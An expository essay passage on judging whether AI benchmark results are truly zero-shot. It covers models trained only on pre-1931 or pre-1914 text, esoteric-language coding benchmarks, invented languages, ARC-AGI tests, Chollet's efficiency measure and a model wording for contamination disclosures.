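*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that instructions to behave as if it were an earlier year don't reliably remove a modern model's later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question. The alternative is to train a new model on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public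 domain in the United States.

talkie has a twin model trained on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. talkie does worse than the twin on standard benchmarks, but removing the questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 closes about half of the gap. The two models score similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

The remaining gap partly reflects differences in the quality of the two corpora, not just missing exposure. All of talkie's text comes from paper, and machine transcription introduces errors. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

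### Learning Python from examples in the prompt

The short Python tasks in HumanEval are a much stricter test of what a model can do without exposure, because no text from before 1931 contains Python, which dates from 1991, or any other modern programming language. Levine and colleagues gave pairs of old-text and web-trained models some randomly chosen Python functions as examples. They then allowed 100 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct.

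The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the web-trained ones, though the share they solved rose slowly with model size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small edit to a program in the prompt. In one case, the prompt included a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the task was to write one that reverses the shift. The model copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

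Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but 100 attempts are a lot for a one-character edit. Suppose that a model copies the function with small random changes and happens to make the right change 3% of the time. The probability that at least one of its 100 attempts is correct is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

To tell understanding from luck, one would need to know how often the model made this edit compared with other equally easy edits.

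Although the prompt contains worked examples, the test is closer to the older sense of "zero-shot" than most tests without examples, because the model had no earlier training in programming. Old books describe letter-shift ciphers, so the training data probably covered the concept behind the reversed shift, even though it did not cover the notation.

### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but they also report leaks. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several New Deal laws, some with the wrong dates. (They report this leak for an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in one place and for the 13-billion-parameter version in another.) Some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany also leaked into the larger model.

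Levine and colleagues give two likely ways that modern text entered the training data. A library catalogue may have the wrong date for a modern document, or an old book may come with a modern introduction or footnotes. They had trained a classifier to recognise anachronistic documents by their n-grams, but it missed some. They also found that modern vision-language models tend to insert modern facts into the old texts they transcribe, so using them to improve transcription could make the problem worse.

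These leaks barely weaken the Python result, since a stray account of the 1940s would not teach a model to write Python. They matter much more for tests of whether a model could have predicted historical events or rediscovered later inventions, which are among the uses Levine and colleagues envision.

Information can also leak in through post-training. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, its developers first fine-tuned it on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged talkie's answers, and talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the developers fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

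A judge's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, but many choices can add up. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote its answers as listicles. The conversations with Claude Opus could pass on more information, because a modern model wrote half of each one. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. The version without post-training is the safer choice for testing what a model can do without prior exposure.

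### Measuring leaks in a model from 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to measure how well models of this type respect their cutoffs. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They collected short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia and calculated how surprising each one was to a model, in bits per byte:

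surprise = −log₂ p(text) / (length of the text in bytes)

If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, for example, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.604 on descriptions of later ones. Over 100 bytes, the difference is about 37 bits, so the model assigns a typical later description a probability about 130 billion times lower than a typical earlier one. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, the surprise stays roughly level across the centuries.

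The rise after 1913 is expected if the cutoff worked, but it has other possible causes. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, applied a similar test to year-by-year histories. Surprise at later years also rose in models of older text that had no cutoff at 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the test work. A change in subject matter or style could produce part of the rise. An average over hundreds of events would also hide a handful of leaks.

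Luo and colleagues therefore asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict rule, an answer counted only if it gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed rule didn't require the right year. The table gives the percentage of answers from the post-trained versions of the models that counted.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
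|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The leak rates look tiny, but the models also failed to recall most of the events that they could legitimately have known about. TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of about 7 of the 1,168 later events. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, then its corpus covers about

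7 / 0.203 ≈ 34

of the later events, or 3% of them. The same calculation for talkie gives about 17 of 1,025. These are rough figures. Leaked events probably appear less often in the corpus than earlier ones, so the models would recall them less often and the true numbers would be higher. On the other hand, some of the relaxed answers may be lucky guesses.

Collecting only one answer per event also misses some leaks. In one run of the test, talkie described the start of the New Deal, but its strict leak rate in the published run was zero. Without post-training, talkie recalled only 2.9% of earlier events under the strict rule, so if a model can't yet answer questions well, its failure to describe later events is weak evidence that it never saw them in training.

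Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their probable sources. An early version of TypewriterLM contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a volume of the journal of the US House of Representatives. The library had catalogued the whole series under 1789, the year it began, so later volumes passed the date filter. Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 probably came from a report on mineral resources, part of a series that began in 1882. The researchers have not found the source of a third leak, about the International Labour Organization.

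TypewriterLM's developers were stricter than talkie's about post-training. The example answers could use only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Modern models were still involved. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed, and a language model helped select examples.

### Old models and modern tests

Restricting the corpus also removes modern prose, which can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. To study this, Luo and colleagues selected items about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, from HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of them in the style and setting of an earlier century. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

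| Model | Timeless items, modern wording | Timeless items, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |

On the rewritten questions, the two modern models lost 7 and 12 points, while TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 gained nearly 4. talkie's gain was too small to be significant. If the rewriting had only made the questions harder or easier, all the scores should have moved in the same direction. Familiar wording therefore helps both modern and old-text models, so comparing an old-text model with a modern one on a modern benchmark overstates the difference in ability.

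### Obscure programming languages

Training a model from scratch is expensive, and the result is much weaker than current models. To test the strongest models, researchers have to accept their existing training data and look for tasks unlikely to be in it. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five "esoteric" programming languages, which hobbyists designed to be strange rather than useful. All five can in principle express any program that Python can.

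Brainfuck has eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. To add the number in one cell to the next, a programmer writes [->+<], which means "until this cell is zero, subtract one, move right, add one and move back". In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions.

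Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. They gave each problem, along with documentation for the language, to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 6.2% in any of the obscure languages. Three worked examples added 0.8 percentage points on average. Letting the models run their programs and correct them up to five times raised the best result to 11.2%. Nearly all successes were on the easiest problems.

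To measure how rare the languages are, they counted the GitHub projects labeled with each one. Python has 684,596, about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. They also argue that developers have no commercial reason to include the rare languages in post-training.

Models are unlikely to have had extensive practice in these languages, but they may still have seen them. A web-scale corpus could easily include tutorials and many of the 2,028 Brainfuck projects. The problems are standard exercises, and the corpus probably contains many Python versions of them. The combination of a familiar algorithm with an unfamiliar notation is rare.

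### Agents that write the code indirectly

Three months after the benchmark appeared, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on four of the languages. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The agents could edit files, run programs without limit and keep their work from one problem to the next. For each problem, they could submit a solution to hidden tests up to three times.

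GPT-5.4 now averaged 99.7%. The next table compares the best agent results with Sharma and Chopra's best results across all their prompting methods.

| Language | GitHub projects | Best score in the original study | Best score by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
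| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. On one early problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed every test. In Python it could name memory cells and reuse code instead of tracking every position in a long string of symbols.

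When Sharma and colleagues banned this technique in Brainfuck, the number of problems Opus solved, out of 80, fell from 64 to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. Replacing Python with JavaScript or Rust made much less difference. With Rust, Opus still solved 55 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 79. So the agents needed a familiar language to work in, but not necessarily Python.

Once an agent using metaprogramming has a working generator, much of each remaining problem is ordinary Python programming, which the model has practiced extensively. The agent still has to understand Brainfuck well enough to build the generator, which is an achievement, but a score of 99% doesn't show how well the model would do without relevant exposure. Sharma and colleagues say they can't inspect the training data, and they don't claim that the languages are new to the models.

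### Missing exposure or difficult notation?

The original study attributes the low scores to scarce training data. The best support for this is how the programs failed. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid, but many did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% could not run at all. Sharma and Chopra interpret this to mean that the model has learned the syntax of the first two languages but not of the other three, which are rarer.

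Their own counts don't fit this very well. They place Befunge-98 among the better-represented languages and Whitespace among the rarer ones, although Whitespace has more GitHub projects. Befunge-98 also had the highest scores in the original study, though it has fewer than a twentieth as many projects as Brainfuck. When writing Whitespace, models often added visible characters, such as an English introduction, even when explicitly told not to. A tendency to write visible text may explain those failures just as well as rarity does.

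Scarcity explains the agents' results even less well. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker agents, solved 81.3% of the problems in Whitespace but 5% in Brainfuck, even though Brainfuck has 16 times as many projects. GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100% in Whitespace once it could test its programs freely, so the first score can't have been the limit of what its training had prepared it to do. Even in Brainfuck without metaprogramming, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems as an agent, compared with 5 in the original study.

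Sharma and Chopra argue that the difficulty of the languages alone doesn't explain such low scores, because AI systems have solved Olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries. But keeping track of thousands of unlabelled symbols without being able to run the program is a different kind of difficulty from that of a mathematical proof, and people find it hard too.

A low score in these languages therefore probably reflects both rarity and awkward notation, and the benchmark can't separate the two. Sharma and Chopra suggest a better experiment: invent a small language, keep its syntax fixed, and vary how much of it a model sees in training. If accuracy rose with the number of training examples, notation could not explain the increase, because it would not have changed.

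### Invented human languages

A language invented for the test avoids the problem of old tutorials, but many constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon, have been on the web for decades. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on translation between English and 21 existing constructed languages. Some of these languages take their vocabulary from natural languages, so anyone who knows a little Spanish or Italian can easily guess the meaning of the Interlingua sentence that begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere". Others, such as Kotava, have words made up from scratch.

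Models with downloadable weights did much better when the vocabulary was borrowed. When translating into English, they averaged 35.2 for languages with borrowed words and 14.5 for languages with made-up words, on a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference translation. Jeong and colleagues also searched the corpus of OLMo 2 for phrases from each language. Among languages with borrowed words, those with more matches tended to have higher scores, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two directions of translation. They found no such relationship among languages with made-up words, but there are only five of these, so this is weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter for them.

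A language can thus be almost absent from a corpus and still be partly familiar to a model trained on related languages. Someone who designs a language for a test should think about the grammar as well as make up the words. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, asked models to rearrange English sentences to fit nine invented grammars. In a grammar that puts the verb first, "the cat caught the fish" becomes "caught the cat the fish".

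Eight of the grammars resemble those of real languages, such as Turkish and Welsh, and the ninth is an extremely unusual mixture. The models handled patterns that are common across languages better than rare ones. Taguchi and Sproat point out that moving the object to the front of a sentence is in principle no harder than moving the verb to the end, though far fewer languages put the object first. GPT-4 likewise had trouble with unusual letter shifts. But the ninth grammar also has complicated word forms, so a low score on it could come from difficulty as well as rarity.

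In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) came closer to a strict zero-shot test. They described the rules of fictional languages in ordinary English and gave no example sentences. They chose rules that conflict with common patterns in real text, so a model that relied only on which words usually occur together would tend to give the wrong answer. They collected 50 answers per rule from each of several models, including GPT-4o and the open-data model OLMo. Performance varied widely, but some answers matched the translation keys exactly.

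The rules combine unusual features in ways that probably appear nowhere in the corpus, so the models are unlikely to have produced the exact matches by copying. The results support Zimmerman and colleagues' conclusion that models can do more than reproduce superficial statistical patterns. The researchers don't claim that the models reason as people do. The *type* of task may still have been familiar, because a corpus contains plenty of word games, codes and grammar exercises, and post-training gives models a lot of practice at following written rules.

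### Problems that nobody has solved

The corpus can't contain the solution to a problem that no one has solved. An example from 2025 concerns multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). The method taught in schools uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is also a 2 × 2 arrangement of smaller matrices, so applying his method at both levels takes

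7 × 7 = 49

multiplications. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs, found a method that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Sharma and Chopra describe this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

If nobody had found a method before AlphaEvolve did, AlphaEvolve can't have copied it. Such a method is much stronger evidence that an AI system can produce something absent from its training data than a score on a benchmark whose answers somebody already knew.

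A web-scale corpus would lack the solution, but it is likely to contain the question, Strassen's method and decades of related work. The task type, concepts and domain would then be familiar to the model.

An AI system can also learn about an open problem while working on it. AlphaEvolve, for example, tests many candidates, keeps the best, and gets information from each test. This isn't leakage, because it happens during deployment, but it means the result depends on the search as well as on what the model learned in training.

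A problem with no known answer works as a test only once, because the solution soon becomes available for training later models. It can also be hard to tell whether a problem is unsolved. Sharma and Chopra recount a study in which an agent based on Google's Gemini worked on 700 problems that a public database of Paul Erdős's conjectures listed as open. The agent addressed 13 of them, but for 8 of these it had found a solution already in the literature. The other 5 solutions appeared to be new, though they could repeat unpublished work, which a literature search can't find.

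## Which conclusions depend on a task being unseen

It is hard to show that a task is unseen, so it helps to know when this matters. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it hard to call anything zero-shot learning, but they also give a reason not to worry about it.

### The face-recognition reply

Their example is a system that has to recognise new people when they come back on later days. Developers would normally test it on people absent from the training data, because most of the people it is used on will be absent from that data too. But if the training data included everyone alive, the system would not have to generalise to new people, and its users would still be happy with it as long as it worked well for everyone. Similarly, a language model that "contains all information about the world" would encounter nothing new in deployment.

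This is a good reply if the users only want their faces recognised, but it depends on more complete training data than real corpora provide.

A corpus could include everyone and still have thousands of pictures of some people and one blurred picture of others. Suppose the system is right 99.9% of the time for 99% of the world's 8 billion people, and 80% of the time for the rest. Its average accuracy is 99.7%, but it fails one time in five for 80 million people. Low scores on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" showed that image models have this weakness. To find out whether a system works for everyone, testers have to measure its accuracy on rare cases separately, but those cases don't have to be unseen.

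The world also changes after the knowledge cutoff. About 130 million babies are born each year, so after one year about 1.6% of people would be new to the system, and everyone else would look a little older. Language models likewise have to handle new laws, products and software versions. Unless developers keep retraining, the ability to handle unseen cases soon matters again.

The reply also assumes exposure to the cases that the system will meet in *use*, whereas contamination is exposure to the *test*. A system that has memorised the test photographs can match them from memory, but this won't help with the picture that an airport camera takes tomorrow. If accuracy on seen cases is the same in the test as in use, and likewise for unseen cases, the test overstates accuracy in use by

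(share of test items seen − share of real cases seen) × (accuracy on seen cases − accuracy on unseen cases)

When exposure is equally common in both places, the first bracket is zero and the score is a fair guide to performance in use. In the face-recognition example, both shares are 100%.

### Four conclusions from one score

People draw different conclusions from a zero-shot score, and each is vulnerable to different kinds of exposure.

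| Conclusion | Exposure that undermines it |
|---|---|
| The model is useful on this task | Test items or semantic duplicates, if the model has seen more of the test than of the cases it will meet in use |
| Model A is better than model B | Test items or semantic duplicates that A has seen more of; also practice at the task type, if the comparison is between methods |
| The model generalises to new tasks | The task type, even if every test item is new |
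| The model will cope with situations nobody has tested | Anything that the test shares with the training data and the new situations lack, including the domain |

Suppose an insurer tests model A on 1,000 questions about whether a household policy covers a particular loss. The prompt contains the policy and the question but no worked examples, and the model gets 84% right. Its pretraining corpus has semantic duplicates of 400 of the questions. The model scores 96% on those 400 questions and 76% on the other 600.

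Whether the model is *useful* depends on what customers ask. If they mostly ask about burst pipes and stolen bicycles, the corpus may cover 40% of their questions too, and the insurer can expect 84% accuracy. If it covers only 5% of them, the overstatement is

(0.40 − 0.05) × (96 − 76) = 7 points

and the insurer should expect 77%. General practice at insurance questions does no harm here, because it helps with real customers as much as with the test.

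Model B scores 79% on the same test, so A looks better by 5 points. But B's corpus has duplicates of only 100 questions. B scores 97% on those and 77% on the rest, so if the corpus covers 5% of customers' questions, B can be expected to get 78% right and A 77%. A one-point difference on a test of this size doesn't show which model is better. Comparing them on questions with no duplicates in either corpus would be safer, because one model's unseen questions may be harder than the other's.

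An insurer choosing between the models doesn't need to know whether A is ahead because it was trained on this type of question, but a researcher who wants to credit A's training method does. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore gave every model the same fine-tuning before comparing them.

Even if all 1,000 questions were new to model A, its corpus would probably still have many examples of people applying a written policy to a claim, so the score would not show that the model *generalises to new tasks*. The size of the test doesn't help, since all the questions belong to one task. Stronger evidence would come from many different types of task, all reserved for the test.

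The conclusion about *untested situations* is the hardest to support. The insurer may start selling a new kind of policy, or customers may word their claims to mislead the model. The test included neither situation, so the 84% would be weak evidence of how the model would handle them, even if the corpus contained nothing about insurance.

One way to do better is to measure what each situation demands of a model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate the demands of 16,108 test items on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and understanding of other minds. A model's results on those items determine its ability level on each scale. If a new item demands level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, the method predicts that the model will fail. For tasks and benchmarks held out from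 the predictor, this worked better than predicting from embeddings or with a fine-tuned model.

An average score is much less informative. Zhou and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition hardly helps anyone predict whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be easy. One of their scales, atypicality, rates how unusual an item is, to account for a model's familiarity with it from training. But a language model judges this without searching the training corpus, and the method can't predict difficulties that none of the scales covers.

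### Learning relative to experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed measuring how much a model learns from the experience it has had, instead of requiring that it have no experience of a task. He accepts skill as the right measure when the aim is simply to get a task done, but rejects it as a measure of intelligence because developers can increase skill as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge.

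Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what a system has before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. For one task and one course of training, a simplified version of his formula is

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

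Each quantity is a fraction of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing for someone who knows the shortest program that fits the training examples.

For example, suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long and 600 of those bits are still missing, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. Two learners reach the same score after the same training. One started with 100 relevant bits and gained 400 from the training, so its efficiency is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1.2. The other started with 700 and gained 100, so its efficiency is 0.6 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.75.

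Pretraining goes into the denominator whether we call it a prior or experience. A model pretrained on a large corpus can therefore still get credit for generalising, but it gets less credit for a task it had nearly learned from that corpus.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that this kind of efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. This doubt matters little for zero-shot scores, where the issue is generalisation, whether or not we call it intelligence.

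A more serious problem is that nobody can calculate the formula for a web-scale corpus, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Counting tokens is a poor substitute, since most of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are irrelevant to any given task, while a few hundred might reveal the answer. Outsiders can't even count the training tokens of a closed model. The formula also leaves out the work needed to find a solution, a difficulty Finzi and colleagues illustrated with chess.

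Experience is easier to count in a model with no pretraining. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the test Chollet introduced with his definition. CompressARC starts from random weights and trains on one puzzle at a time, so all its experience of a puzzle comes from that puzzle. Its priors are harder to count, because its designers built knowledge of such puzzles into the network.

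### The ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI controls priors and experience through the choice of tasks, so that testers don't have to measure them. Each puzzle in the first two versions has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule and requires only "Core Knowledge", such as an understanding of objects, simple geometry and counting, which children usually have by the age of four. The puzzles used for official scores are private.

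This did not keep models from becoming familiar with the type of puzzle. The prompts represent colours as numbers without saying which number is which colour, but Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. Chollet and colleagues conclude that its training data included plenty of ARC material, though they can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised scores. The model's familiarity doesn't mean that private puzzles leaked, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, and after enough practice a new one may differ little from one the model has already solved.

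*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Training from scratch rules out pretraining on a web-scale corpus, but the model may still have trained extensively on similar puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, describes 110 private games that the designers deliberately made unlike the 25 public ones. To check for novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

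The scoring rewards learning quickly. For each level,

score = (human actions / model actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median for testers who finished the level, and a cap limits the credit for beating it. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%. Actions are a form of experience that anyone can count, so this comes closer to Chollet's ratio than a simple percentage of games won. But it counts only experience gained during the game and leaves out everything the model learned in pretraining.

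When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The table gives scores in per cent under two conditions. The standard software lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

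| Model | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard conditions with 81.2%. Exposure in training does not cause the gaps between the columns. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 from retaining its reasoning and condensing its history.

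These results are strong evidence that current models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people can, but weaker evidence that they can do a new type of task, because developers may have trained them on many similar games. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect the training data of closed models.

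*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder states that "No weights are trained on the test games". But one of the submissions used weights from reinforcement learning, and the system was built to record its own sessions for such training, so it may still have been trained on the same type of task.

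Engineers' knowledge can have an equally large effect. The foundation hired researchers to write supporting software for three public games, then tried it on the others. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked on, so the example shows that such software transfers unreliably to unseen games. The foundation instead takes it as evidence that the software doesn't transfer to them.

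Even a perfect score on new games doesn't show how well a model will do at other work. When GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the Brazilian site TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) that users were complaining of failures. Neither the complaints nor the game scores can measure how often a model fails at other work.

### People also bring experience

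The people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 were new to the games, but they had spent years handling solid objects, and many had presumably played other video games. Every adult has some relevant experience, so it would be unfair to require a model to have none. A fairer comparison withholds the same information from people and models, which in ARC-AGI-3 is the rules and goals of the private games.

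Language models are trained on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 44 million words a year. At three-quarters of a word per token, that person would need about 100,000 years to read Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. An examiner can usually assume that a candidate hasn't read an unpublished question or a close paraphrase of it, unless someone has leaked it, but that assumption needs checking when the candidate is a language model.

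Experience with a task is also acceptable when the aim is to get work done. Clients pay for a lawyer's experience with hundreds of similar cases, but they would object if the lawyer had passed the qualifying exam by memorising a stolen answer sheet, because the exam result would be weak evidence of how the lawyer would handle their cases.

Chollet tries to make the comparison fair by using only tasks that depend on priors close to those people are born with. This limits the advantage of specialised knowledge, but the learners' histories still differ. A child develops an understanding of objects partly from innate abilities, while a model must get an equivalent from its training data or design.

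### How to word a zero-shot claim

A tester can avoid most of these problems by describing the test instead of relying on the label "zero-shot". For model A and the insurance questions, an accurate statement might read:

> Model A answered 840 of 1,000 insurance questions correctly (84%). Each prompt contained an instruction, a policy and a question, with no worked examples. The model had no web access, and we did not fine-tune it for this task. Its developer has published the pretraining corpus but not the post-training data. We searched the whole corpus for shared runs of 13 words, and we used a language model to check the 100 passages closest in meaning to each question. It missed 30% of the duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. We found duplicates of 400 questions. Accuracy was 96% on those questions and 76% on the rest. We do not claim that the task was new to the model, because we have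 not ruled out further duplicates, exposure during post-training, or practice at this type of question.

If the developer had published neither the corpus nor any overlap statistics, the tester would have to remove the sentences about the search and could write instead, "We could not search the training data, so we do not know how many of these questions, or similar ones, it contains."
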